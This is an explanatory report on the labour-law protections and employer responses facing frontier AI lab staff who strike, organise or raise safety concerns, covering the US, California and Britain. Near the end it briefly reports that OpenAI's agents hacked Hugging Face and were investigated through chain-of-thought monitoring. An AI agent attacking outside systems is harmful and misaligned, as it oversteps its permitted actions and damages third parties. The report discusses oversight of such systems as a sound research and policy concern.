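Even when the law protects a strike, the company can sometimes give the strikers' jobs to other people. In *NLRB v. Mackay Radio* (1938), a telegraph company brought in staff from other cities during a strike in San Francisco. The Supreme Court held that the company did not have to remove these workers to make room for returning strikers, but could not refuse to take strikers back because of their union activism.

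Strikers' legal protection depends on why they are striking. If they want better pay or conditions, the employer may replace them permanently but may not dismiss them. If they are protesting against an unfair labour practice, which is an employer's breach of the Act, the employer may not dismiss or permanently replace them. People striking because their lab had unlawfully fired an organiser would have this stronger protection.

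Strikers who are permanently replaced remain employees, so Alexander is not quite right to describe permanent replacement as filling strikers' jobs and then "firing them after the strike". Once they offer unconditionally to return, the company must call them back when a suitable job becomes free. This might not take long at a lab hiring as fast as Anthropic, but the company doesn't have to pay them while they wait.

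### Enforcing the law in late 2026

A dismissed employee cannot sue under the NLRA herself. She has six months to file a charge with one of the NLRB's regional offices, whose staff investigate it. The General Counsel then decides whether to prosecute, and nobody can appeal against a refusal, as The Legal 500's *New NLRB Initiatives Signal Shifting Enforcement Priorities Under GC Carey* (2026) explains. If the case goes ahead, an administrative judge hears it. The losing side can appeal to the Board's members and then to a federal court.

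If she wins, the NLRB can order the company to take her back and pay her lost earnings, minus what she earned elsewhere. It cannot fine the company or award punitive damages. Andrias, a law professor, calls the penalties for illegally firing organisers "so weak that they are nearly nonexistent". Since its 2022 *Thryv* decision, the NLRB has also ordered compensation for other direct and foreseeable financial losses. This could help a researcher whose shares were worth more than her salary, but the current General Counsel, Crystal Carey, plans to challenge the decision.

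Contested cases take years. The Baltimore machinists waited more than three years for a final ruling, and the Walmart and Jimmy John's cases each took about six. In these disputes one side fought for as long as it could, and many others settle early. But a lab with billions in cash can afford to appeal. If it dismissed a researcher in December 2026 and she won in 2030, AI agents might be doing her old job by then. Slow courts therefore hurt workers who need the law's protection, although Alexander counts them as an advantage for strikers who break the rules.

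The NLRB can decide cases again after nearly a year in which it could not. President Trump removed a member in January 2025, which left the Board without the three members it needs. During that time, employers could stall a case indefinitely by appealing, former officials told NOTUS, a news site. Two new members took office on 7 January 2026, Bloomberg Government's *NLRB Faces Hefty Case Backlog as New Members Formally Join Board* (2026) reported. One of them had put the backlog at 500 cases, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Mountain of Work*. The agency is also short of money and closed its Memphis office in October to save some, according to Law360's *NLRB Closes Memphis Subregional Office*.

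Since August the Board has had three Republican members and one Democrat, which gives the Republicans the three votes traditionally needed to overturn a precedent. Carey, who used to represent employers, told regional offices in February to favour early settlements and to keep the tougher remedies for the worst cases. Troutman Pepper Locke also report that the Supreme Court ruled this year, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, that the president must be able to remove officials who exercise executive power. Trump has called the alarm about AI a "hoax" and can probably dismiss the officials who handle these cases, so people who strike to slow AI down can't count on a sympathetic hearing.

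### What California's whistleblower law adds

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the safety of frontier AI, forbids AI developers from punishing "covered employees" for reporting certain dangers, or using contracts to silence them. Under the text published by FindLaw, the employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's safety rules. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. Human extinction is large enough to qualify, but a general belief that AI may kill everyone is probably not specific enough. Test results that show a particular model attacking outside systems might be.

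The law's main weakness is that it covers few people. It defines a covered employee as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls "quite narrow". An engineer who trains models may not qualify, although she might be the first to notice a problem. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* reads the law more broadly and says that every employee is protected when reporting a violation of the law. The section on FindLaw mentions only covered employees. But California's general whistleblower law already protects anyone who reports a suspected breach of the law to the authorities or to a manager, so the institute may be right in practice.

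Before California's AI safety bill passed, legislators removed contractors from its whistleblower protections and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. San Francisco Public Press's *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* argues that the fine print makes the law much narrower than it looks.

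Lawyers disagree about what an employee could win. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) says she can sue for damages, an injunction and her legal fees, while Tech Policy Press criticises the lack of compensatory and punitive damages. The courts will have to settle this. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reports that a former xAI engineer sued in California in June 2026, claiming that the company had fired him after he repeatedly warned about the safety of its chatbot Grok, but the case may be decided under other laws.

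SB 53 protects reports to the authorities, to the employee's own managers and to colleagues with the power to investigate. It doesn't protect strikes or newspaper interviews. But California's general law also protects someone who refuses to take part in an activity that would break the law. An engineer told to help falsify a safety report could refuse that one task and be protected even if she acted alone, when the NLRA would not normally help her.

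### Staff in London

British law protects DeepMind's staff more than American law does if a union organises the strike, but often much less if no union does. The union must have a trade dispute, meaning a dispute between workers and their own employer that relates "wholly or mainly" to matters such as pay, conditions, dismissals or the allocation of work. Otherwise the company can ask a court to stop the strike.

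Two older cases suggest how judges might treat a strike over AI. In 1977 a union threatened to stop the BBC from broadcasting the FA Cup final to South Africa, in protest against apartheid. The Court of Appeal decided in *BBC v Hearn* that this was not a trade dispute. Lord Denning suggested that it might have become one if the union had asked for a contract term letting its members refuse such broadcasts. The DeepMind organisers' demand for a right to refuse projects is similar to such a term. But a judge in the House of Lords later warned that a union cannot turn an unrelated dispute into one about working conditions just by demanding a new contract term.

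In the other case, telephone engineers refused in 1983 to connect Mercury, a new private company, to British Telecom's network. Their union said they feared redundancies, but the Court of Appeal thought they were mainly campaigning against the government's policy of opening the market to competition. DeepMind staff who went on strike over automation would have to show that they were mainly worried about their jobs, and a judge might not believe them if their leaflets were all about human extinction.

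The union also has to hold a secret ballot and win a majority of the votes. The Employment Rights Act 2025 cut the notice the union must give the employer before a strike from fourteen days to ten, and extended the validity of a successful ballot from six months to twelve. The Act also abolishes the rule that at least half the members must vote, from a date that ministers choose. The unions can ballot their members without recognition from DeepMind.

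If the strike meets these conditions, dismissing someone for taking part is automatically unfair. This protection used to end after twelve weeks in most cases, but the 2025 Act removed the limit. A tribunal can award compensation, currently capped at the lower of a year's pay and roughly £120,000. The government plans to remove the cap in January 2027, which would matter a great deal to people paid largely in shares.

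In London, a union can also ballot for action short of a strike, so a research strike could be protected there, though not in San Francisco. One ballot can cover several short walkouts. The employer may still withhold pay from people who do only part of their job.

Staff who copied the Baltimore machinists would have little legal protection against dismissal. Union members who walk out without their union's authorisation generally lose the right to claim unfair dismissal. If none of the strikers belongs to a union, the company can usually avoid claims by dismissing all of them, but it could face claims if it dismissed only some.

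British whistleblowing law is broader than SB 53. It covers any worker, including many contractors, who reports a danger to somebody's health or safety and reasonably believes that doing so is in the public interest. Compensation has no upper limit. The law gives the most protection to reports made to the employer or a regulator, and a worker who goes to the press has to meet much stricter conditions.

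### The security guards' strike

The strike by guards at AI company offices is an example of an ordinary American strike. Thousands of them walked out across California on 18 September 2026, KQED's *Bay Area Security Workers Guarding Big Tech Offices Strike* (2026) reported. They wanted better benefits and a path to a minimum wage of $30 an hour. The median guard in the state earned $20.09, and employers had offered a rise of 65 cents over two years, according to World Journal's *灣區科技巨頭保全明晨擬罷工 全加州1.4萬人最後協商*.

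Their strike easily passes the legal tests because they are employees of security firms, they act through a union and their demands are about pay. The union also called the walkout an unfair-labour-practice strike because, it said, some firms had bargained in bad faith, spied on staff and punished them unfairly. The union's label does not decide the matter, but if the NLRB accepted it, the firms could not permanently replace the strikers.

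The guards need this protection more than researchers do. Staff turnover in their industry was almost 92 per cent in 2024, so employers are used to replacing them. Even so, the possibility of a strike disrupted a frontier lab. In late August Anthropic told its San Francisco staff to work from home for two days after a contractor warned of a walkout, although the union had not yet held a strike vote, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic staff told to work from home*.

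### What a dismissed researcher loses

For many researchers the greatest financial loss would be unvested equity. The paper gains on Anthropic options at the end of September included about $46 billion that had not yet vested. Employees normally lose their unvested equity when they leave, whether they resign or are dismissed. The company may also offer them severance pay in return for a promise not to criticise it. A 2023 NLRB decision, *McLaren Macomb*, made it unlawful even to offer an agreement that broadly waives employees' rights under the NLRA, but The Legal 500 lists it among the precedents that the board's new majority may revisit.

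Suppose a researcher earns $600,000 a year and has $3 million in unvested shares. If her lab dismisses her, she is out of work for six months and loses $300,000 in salary. Her next employer replaces half of her shares, so she loses another $1.5 million, and she pays $50,000 in legal fees. Her total loss is $1.85 million. If joining a strike carries a 10 per cent chance of dismissal, the expected cost is $185,000. A one-in-three chance of recovering everything through the courts would reduce that to about $123,000.

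These numbers are invented, and the average is a poor guide to her risk because she will lose either nothing or $1.85 million. Losing that much may be unbearable for someone with a large mortgage. Unvested shares make up about four-fifths of the loss, so a colleague whose shares have all vested would lose much less if dismissed.

The calculation also leaves out her right to stay in the country. Under federal immigration rules, someone on an H-1B visa does not lose her status merely by taking part in a strike. If she is dismissed, however, she has up to 60 days to find a new sponsor. An order to reinstate her is of little use if it comes four years later, after she has settled her family abroad.

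A dismissed employee also loses access to unreleased models, internal test results and the office chat, where she could have warned colleagues.

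## How employers respond to organised staff

An employer that wants to stop its staff from organising can dismiss people, give staff what they want, take up their cause itself, invite them to talks, or make the subject harder to discuss at work. Managers often do several of these at once.

| Response | What the employer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concede | Changes its own conduct in the way staff asked | Google gave up a military drone contract after protests in 2018 |
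| Endorse the demand but keep control | Supports the aim publicly and decides for itself whether and how to act on it | OpenAI and Anthropic backed their employees' "Pacing the Frontier" letter in 2026 |
| Offer a process | Agrees to talks or a committee without agreeing to any demand | Google offered to meet DeepMind's unions through a conciliation service in 2026 |
| Restrict internal discussion | Changes the rules for everyone on what they may say, ask or see at work | Google discouraged political debate among staff in 2019 |
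| Discipline individuals | Warns, demotes or dismisses particular people | Google dismissed about 50 people over protests in 2024 |
| Replace the workers | Gives the work to other people, another company or AI agents | Google ended a contract with a firm whose unionised staff worked on YouTube Music |

A company that concedes has to change what it does, as Google did when it gave up the drone contract and its engineers stopped analysing the footage. OpenAI could endorse "Pacing the Frontier" without changing anything, because the letter was a request to the US government.

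A process for handling staff requests can lead to a concession, but it can also split up the people making them. In April 2026 more than 600 workers whom Oracle had laid off signed a joint letter asking for better severance pay. According to Bansal, Oracle told them it would only accept individual letters. They sent those too, but nothing changed. Human-resources staff replied through a ticketing system, giving neither their names nor any explanation.

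It can be hard to tell whether an employer has replaced workers because they organised. About 40 YouTube Music workers in Texas were employed by a contractor, Cognizant. They went on strike in early 2023 and voted unanimously for a union that April, but Google refused to bargain because it did not consider itself their employer. In February 2024, while some of them were asking Austin's city council for support, they learned that their jobs were ending. Google said the contract had simply expired.

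An employer may also punish protesters and then grant part of what they wanted. In August 2025 Microsoft dismissed four employees after protests at its headquarters against Israel's use of its cloud services, including a sit-in at the office of its president, Brad Smith. A month later Smith announced that Microsoft had cut off an Israeli military unit from some of those services, and he credited an investigation by the Guardian. A company that wants to change course without encouraging more sit-ins has good reason to punish the protesters and credit something else for the change. This also makes it hard for staff to know whether their protest helped.

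### How often employers retaliate

Good figures on how tech companies respond to organised staff are hard to find. The best-known record of protests in the industry is Collective Action in Tech, an archive that volunteers compile from public reports. It sorts petitions, strikes and union drives by type and grievance, but not by the employer's response, so it can't be used to calculate how often employers make concessions. It would also miss requests that managers granted privately, because it relies on public reports.

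Emily Mazo of Columbia University, who studies collective action among tech workers, told Bansal that workers who had protested over social issues from about 2014 to 2019 had "largely either experienced retaliation or been ignored". This is an expert's impression, not a count, and the two best-known protests at Google in 2018 both won some concessions.

There are better figures for American union elections, although they cover all industries. *Unlawful* (McNicholas and colleagues, 2019) matched elections held in 2016 and 2017 with charges filed at the NLRB. Employers were accused of breaking the law in 41.5 per cent of the elections, and of illegally firing workers in about a fifth. Some of these accusations were probably unfounded. Bronfenbrenner's *No Holds Barred* (2009) surveyed the lead organisers of 562 campaigns between 1999 and 2003, who reported dismissals in 34 per cent of them.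 Organisers may blame the campaign for dismissals that had another cause, but counting charges leaves out the many dismissed workers who never file one.

The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank partly funded by unions, published both studies. They suggest that dismissals during union campaigns are common in the United States. Researchers are scarce, so frontier labs may be more reluctant to fire them than other employers are to fire people they can easily replace, but neither study tests this.

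### Google's concessions in 2018

Google has the longest public record of any frontier lab in responding to organised staff. In 2017 it began helping the US Department of Defense analyse drone footage with AI, under a programme called Project Maven. Many employees only learned of this in early 2018. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to cancel the project and promise never to build "warfare technology", and about a dozen resigned. Andrias recounts that staff also questioned executives at company meetings and set up an online group to discuss ways of protesting.

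Bloomberg reported in June 2018 that nine influential Google engineers had refused to build an "air gap", a security feature the company needed to win more sensitive military contracts. Managers postponed the feature in response. This is probably the closest precedent for refusing particular tasks, as some lab researchers now discuss doing.

That same month Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the Maven contract when it ran out in 2019. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, then published a set of AI principles. They ruled out weapons, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, but allowed Google to do other military work. Greene had told staff that the contract was worth only $9 million, but leaked emails showed that managers had hoped it might grow to $250 million a year, so the concession may have cost Google far more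 than the contract was worth.

In October 2018 Google also dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its new principles, and that it lacked some of the required security certifications.

The largest protest came on 1 November 2018, when about 20,000 Google employees and contractors walked out, by the organisers' estimate. They were angry about how the company handled sexual harassment, especially a $90 million exit package for an executive whom a colleague had accused of sexual misconduct. A week later Google stopped requiring employees to take harassment claims to private arbitration instead of court, and in early 2019 it extended the change to all disputes with employees. It did not grant the demand for an employee representative on its board. Two of the organisers, Meredith Whittaker and Claire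 Stapleton, said managers had retaliated against them, and both left in 2019. Google denied retaliating.

### Google's harder line from 2019

In August 2019 Google issued guidelines that discouraged staff from arguing about politics at work. In November it cut its weekly all-staff meetings, where employees could question executives, to one a month. Pichai blamed people who had leaked what was said there.

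In November 2019 Google dismissed four employees who had taken part in protests, including some over its work for the US border agency. It accused them of breaking its data-security rules. In December it dismissed a fifth, Kathryn Spiers, who had written a browser message telling colleagues about their right to organise. A year later prosecutors at the US National Labor Relations Board accused Google of illegally monitoring and questioning staff, and of illegally dismissing Spiers and one of the four, Laurence Berland. In 2021 they took up the cases of the other three. Berland settled privately that year, almost two years after his dismissal.

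The case also revealed Project Vivian, Google's internal campaign against unions. According to an administrative judge's order, a company lawyer described its aim as convincing employees that "unions suck".

In April 2024 Google staff occupied offices in New York and California over Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with Israel. Google dismissed 28 people the next day and about 20 more over the following week, which is why The National reports 28 dismissals and Lovely reports 50. The organisers said some of those dismissed had not taken part, but Google said it had confirmed that each of them was involved. Pichai told staff that the company was "a business" and no place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics".

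In February 2025, Google removed from its website its promise not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, denied that he had compromised to keep pursuing human-level AI. Lovely recounts that Hassabis pointed to geopolitical uncertainty and said it was no longer safe to assume democratic values would win.

### The letters of 2026 and the Pentagon deal

Early in 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its bans on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for autonomous weapons without human oversight. More than 100 Google AI employees wrote to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, asking Google to set the same limits, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines*. Another letter, "We will not be divided", asked the leaders of Google and OpenAI to stand together with Anthropic. It began with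 175 signatures from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI. Lovely puts the later totals at nearly 1,000 from Google and more than 100 from OpenAI.

In April more than 600 Google employees asked Pichai to refuse all classified work. They thought this was "the only way to guarantee" that Google would not become associated with lethal autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, because they could not check what the military did in secret. Google signed a deal for classified work anyway, letting the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose". OpenAI and several other companies made comparable agreements. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon told the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products, according to Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise*.

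The reported terms of the deals include some of the language that staff had asked for. Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize*, citing The Information, reports that the Pentagon may not use the models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". But under these terms the companies cannot veto the Pentagon's decisions, so no one at Google can enforce the limits.

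### Whether the 2018 concession lasted

Google dropped its promise on weapons after six years and eight months, but it had returned to large military contracts well before then. In December 2022 it won a share of a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. The contract did not break Google's principles, which had always allowed military work other than weapons.

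Employees who did not want to help analyse drone footage got what they wanted, but Palantir took over the work on Maven, so those who hoped to stop the Pentagon from using AI for this failed. Computer Weekly writes that the military has reportedly used Maven to choose targets in the Iran war.

The promise was easy to withdraw because Google had made it alone and nobody outside the company could enforce it. DeepMind's founders had sought firmer guarantees when they sold the company to Google in 2014. According to Lovely, the terms of the sale ruled out military use of DeepMind's technology and gave an independent ethics board control over any human-level AI DeepMind built. The board met once, in 2015. The written terms did not help much once the founders, who were best placed to insist on them, had become Google executives.

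By 2026 Google also had less reason to give in. The table compares the number of people in each protest with the total staff of Alphabet, Google's parent company, at the time. The staff totals leave out contractors, some of whom joined the walkout, so the walkout's share of staff is somewhat too high.

| Protest | People | Share of staff | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven letter, 2018 | about 4,000 | 5% | Google let the contract lapse and published its principles |
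| Walkout, 2018 | about 20,000 | 21% | Google ended forced arbitration |
| Sit-ins, 2024 | about 50 dismissed | 0.03% | Project Nimbus continued |
| Letter on classified work, 2026 | more than 600 | 0.3% | Google signed the deal |

The two protests that won something were much larger, but four cases are too few to show that size was the reason. The job market had changed as well. Dan Freedman, a Google engineer and member of the Alphabet Workers Union, told Bansal that workers no longer have several other jobs to choose from. Refusing the Pentagon had also become riskier for Google. In 2018 it risked losing a small contract and some future business, but in 2026 its executives could see the government trying to cut Anthropic off from the whole defence industry.

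### The DeepMind union

After letters and petitions failed, DeepMind's London staff sought union recognition. In April 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at DeepMind voted on whether to ask Google to recognise the CWU and a second union, Unite. The CWU announced in early May that 98 per cent had voted in favour.

The 98 per cent was a share of the CWU's members at DeepMind, not of the 1,000 or so people the union wanted to represent. A year earlier, the Financial Times had reported that about 300 DeepMind employees were seeking to join the union. If all 300 had joined and voted, 98 per cent of them would be about 29 per cent of the people it wanted to represent. Mint reported that Google had told Fortune "there has been no vote to unionise". That was also true, since nobody had yet balloted the whole staff.

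The members wanted Google to:

- end the use of its AI by Israel and the US military;
- restore its promise not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance;
- set up an independent body to oversee ethics;
- let individuals refuse to work on projects for moral reasons.

They also threatened "research strikes" if management refused. In the version described to the Guardian, which Lovely quotes, staff would hold back major improvements "while avoiding detection by continuing to perform less significant updates". Managers would find it hard to punish people they could not identify in such a covert slowdown, but also hard to tell how much work they were losing. The organisers did at least give the company a reason to worry by telling newspapers about the plan.

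The unions gave Google ten working days to reply. On 19 May Google declined to recognise them voluntarily "to bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday", a spokesperson told AFP (Morningstar, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*), but it offered to meet them through Acas, a public conciliation service. Reuters' headline called this a rejection, while CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) called the coming talks "an historic first".

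Google told staff in an email that the talks could lead to a formal vote of all eligible employees within months, according to tportal's *Pobuna u Googleovu AI carstvu*, a Croatian report based on the Guardian's. Google also promised in the email not to treat anyone differently for joining or not joining a union. It was also facing a legal claim from a DeepMind researcher of Palestinian descent, a member of the CWU's tech branch, who says the company unfairly dismissed him for protesting against its work for Israel. Google disputes this.

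According to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026), Google's offer of talks meant the unions had to wait 20 working days, a period the two sides could agree to extend, before asking the Central Arbitration Committee to force Google to recognise them. The unions applied on 12 November, almost six months after Google's reply. The delay may have suited Google, but the unions may also have used the time to recruit members.

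Meanwhile, Google reached an agreement with a different union, Prospect. The union announced on 2 November that it had won the right to speak to Google's employees across Britain about the benefits of joining a union (Kelly, 2026, *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*). New rules giving unions access to workplaces had taken effect only days before, according to Law360's *Google Inks Deal With Prospect Union Under New UK Rules*, so Google may have agreed to little more than the law would soon have required. A right to talk to staff is also much weaker than a right to bargain on their behalf.

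By 1 December the DeepMind staff were expecting a ballot soon. To win, the unions need more votes for recognition than against, but two organisers told Steinhorn they hoped more than half of the 1,200 employees would take part. According to the employees, management at first argued that unions were undemocratic, but has since become "timid". One reason may be that Liguori published DeepMind's employment contract when she resigned. It barred researchers from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind is now looking to amend these contracts, including those staff have already signed.

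Winning the ballot would not force Google to bargain over its military contracts, although Google could agree to. But agreements between unions and employers in Britain are not usually legally binding, so a promise about military work might last no longer than the one Google made in 2018. The right to refuse projects could last longer if Google wrote it into each employee's employment contract, because employees could then enforce it themselves.

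### The donation that OpenAI's president dropped

OpenAI staff won a more limited concession over politics. Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna had given $25 million to Leading the Future and pledged another $25 million. Leading the Future is a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections. It opposes rules that would "unduly constrain or delay" AI development.

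In May 2026 employees raised this with Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs team. One of them told Transformer that the meeting was tense (*OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*). On 1 June Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, showed staff a draft of a public statement, according to Lovely's *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (2026). OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) then said that the company had never given money to a super PAC, that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity and that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI".

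Two researchers publicly welcomed the statement. One, Shantanu Jain, was pleased that staff could now show it to people who work in Congress. But the statement did not mention that Lehane had advised on setting up the super PAC. In May, the head of an affiliated group had also told Transformer that OpenAI was one of his four funders. OpenAI and Leading the Future both denied that OpenAI had given any money.

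The statement required no sacrifice from the Brockmans, who could still pay the second $25 million. In September the New York Times reported that they had withdrawn that pledge. The withdrawal was a real concession because the group would have less money, although it kept the first $25 million. In October the group was still spending millions on at least 48 congressional races, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders had given it another $50 million.

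Brockman's spokesperson declined to discuss the donations, so it isn't certain that the staff changed his mind. The political backlash against AI may also have influenced him. But employees had been pressing the company about the donation for months, and OpenAI itself lost nothing when he dropped the pledge.

### Endorsing "Pacing the Frontier"

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter eventually had 1,386 signatures, according to Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety at OpenAI. In a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, she guessed that this was 8 to 10 per cent of all frontier-lab employees, which implies a total of about 14,000 to 17,000. Mowshowitz had counted 26,000 in July, which would make the share about 5 per cent.

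OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, which made signing it safer and made its request harder for politicians to dismiss as the work of a few malcontents.

However, endorsing the letter did not require either company to slow down, and any rules that followed would apply to rivals too. An executive would endorse it whether they sincerely wanted such rules or mainly wanted to appear responsible while continuing to race. Staff could learn more from how each company responds to a demand that would restrict it immediately.

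One such demand is that labs let outsiders inspect their systems. In autumn 2026 Anthropic agreed to give staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, "employee-like access" to its internal tools and systems, except for its model designs, which it thought were too likely to leak. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reported that OpenAI ran a pilot with METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, but that METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share. Both companies went further than an endorsement, since outsiders could now find faults that managers had missed or hidden, but the companies still decided what the inspectors could see or publish.

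### Security and trust

Employers have good reasons not to let staff decide which secrets to share. The design of an unreleased model is valuable to competitors and foreign governments. A researcher may trust the outside expert she sends it to, but she cannot know who else has access to that person's phone. If the design leaks, other labs can catch up, which makes it harder for any of them to slow down. OpenAI cited security when it dismissed three safety researchers in October, a day after the New York Times reported that Brockman had withdrawn his pledge.

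Leaks also make companies less open with their own staff. An executive who expects her words to appear in a newspaper will say less at the next meeting, and employees will know less about what the company is doing. Curi notes that many AI companies began as research labs that prized openness, and that some still let researchers criticise the industry on social media. These companies have more to lose from a breach of trust than a company that was never open with its staff.

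Staff reply that they usually try internal channels first. DeepMind's employees had already sent two petitions and raised the subject at all-staff meetings, where the communications team gave what one employee described to The National as "non-answers". A company also has no security reason to forbid criticism that reveals no secrets, and Liguori told Steinhorn that criticism is not the same as disparagement.

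Security is a convincing reason to stop employees from sharing model designs and other information that rivals could use, but not to stop them from discussing public facts, joining a union or refusing a task.

### Whether researchers have a mandate

The employers' strongest political objection is that nobody elected the researchers. They are a small, very well-paid group, and most people affected by AI have no influence over what the researchers want. A government that buys AI for its army answers to voters, and a chief executive answers to a board. If a few hundred engineers can stop a military contract they dislike, a few hundred others could stop a safety rule or a contract to defend an ally. The signers of Google's April letter did not speak even for their colleagues, since more than 99 per cent of the company's staff had not signed it.

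Officials in Washington also have trouble dealing with companies whose policy depends on their researchers. Some told Curi that AI companies switch between opposing and supporting a proposal. A source close to the administration said that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that the company no longer led on policy, although a White House official called it an incredible partner.

Staff reply that nobody elected the executives either. Brockman could promise $50 million to influence elections, far more than most of his critics could afford. When staff asked him to stop, they were objecting to one rich man's influence over policy. Similarly, the signers of "Pacing the Frontier" asked an elected government to act rather than trying to set the pace of AI themselves.

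In *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*, Nedzhvetskaya and Tan (2021) identify three reasons tech workers give for having a say over AI. Workers may be subject to the technology themselves, want control over what they make, or know the systems better than anyone else.

Being affected by AI gives researchers no more say over it than anyone else, because AI affects everyone. People's claim to control their own work is a good reason to let them refuse a task, but it cannot justify deciding what others may build. When an engineer declines to build a weapon, the government can still look for another supplier, as the Pentagon did after Google left Maven.

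Researchers' knowledge is a reason to listen to them. Andrias argues that they can see risks before regulators, lawmakers or the public can, and that society cannot govern AI well without hearing from them. But knowing how a model behaves does not settle how much risk a country should accept, or whether its army should use AI to choose targets.

The objection therefore has little force against the DeepMind staff's demand for a personal right to refuse projects. It has more force against their demand that Google stop supplying the US military, because that would also prevent willing colleagues from doing the work. A pact between the staff of several labs to keep a technology from being built anywhere would need an even stronger justification. Its supporters could reasonably defend it as a stopgap until a government made the decision, but they would then have to accept that decision even if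 they disliked it.

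## How a dismissal looks to outsiders

When a lab dismisses an employee who has criticised it, she often says the lab is punishing her for the criticism, while the lab says she broke a rule. Outsiders can seldom check either claim, but some have to act on what they believe. Legislators may be considering new protections for staff, and recruits want to know whether they could disagree with their managers and keep their jobs. Employees still at the lab have to work out what they can safely say.

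### Why a broken rule settles little

A pretext is a stated reason for dismissal that hides the real one, and it can be true. Suppose an engineer sends a colleague a confidential file through an unapproved app, as many others at her company do. If the company dismisses her for this only because she has criticised her managers, the broken rule is a pretext. To recognise a pretext, outsiders need to know whether the company would have dismissed an employee who had not criticised managers for the same thing.

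An employer may cite a broken rule because that is why it dismissed an employee, or because it is retaliating and admitting the real motive would embarrass it and might lose it a court case. A retaliating employer can often find a broken rule to cite, because labs have many rules about confidential information and anyone who works there for long may break one.

Outsiders can use Bayes' rule to calculate how far an employer's accusation of rule-breaking should change their minds about whether a dismissal was retaliation. The answer depends on how likely the accusation is if the dismissal was retaliation, compared with how likely it is if it was not. Suppose, using invented numbers, that labs dismiss 1,000 critics, 300 of them in retaliation. An outsider who knows nothing else about a case should put the chance of retaliation at 30 per cent. The employer cites a broken rule in 90 per cent of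 the retaliatory dismissals (270) and in all 700 of the others. Of the 970 critics accused of breaking a rule, 270 suffered retaliation, which is 28 per cent, so the accusation lowers the chance by only two percentage points.

Now suppose the outsider learns that the dismissal came soon after the employee criticised the company in public. If this is true of 60 per cent of retaliatory dismissals and 20 per cent of others, it applies to 162 of the 270 retaliatory dismissals and 140 of the 700 others. The chance of retaliation is now 162 out of 302, or 54 per cent.

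People who start with different opinions of the company will still disagree after seeing the same evidence:

| Chance of retaliation at the start | After the company cites a broken rule | After learning about the timing as well |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 23% |
| 30% | 28% | 54% |
| 60% | 57% | 80% |

The timing of a dismissal may deserve less weight than outsiders give it. If an employee criticises her employer every week, any dismissal will come soon after a criticism, so outsiders can't infer the reason from the timing. How the company treated others who broke the rule it cited would be better evidence, but usually only its own staff can see that.

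The example also allows for only two explanations. A company might run a careless investigation and dismiss the wrong person, or dismiss people who were close to a leak as a warning to everyone else. Either dismissal would be unfair, but the company wouldn't be punishing anyone for criticism.

Even proof of retaliation would not show that the critic is right about AI. Managers may want to get rid of someone who exaggerates the danger just as much as someone who describes it accurately.

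### OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026

Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang worked at OpenAI on safety and on making models follow human intentions. One of their main concerns was the chain of thought, the text in which many models work through a problem before they answer. Researchers read it to find out what a model is doing, and OpenAI's staff used it to investigate how the company's agents had hacked Hugging Face in July. In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper that urged developers to preserve researchers' ability to monitor models this way. Wang and leaders from four major labs were co-authors, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times.

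Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In August, Balesni helped write a proposal that companies agree not to adopt designs that hide a model's reasoning. It resembled an earlier proposal by Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of Redwood Research. Balesni says OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing his version. According to an NPR report carried by KJZZ, Wang coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up. She also signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter.

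All three were open about their fears. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* reports that in a post on 10 September, Balesni put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10 per cent. Korbak wrote the next day that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but "very happy" that he was allowed to say so.

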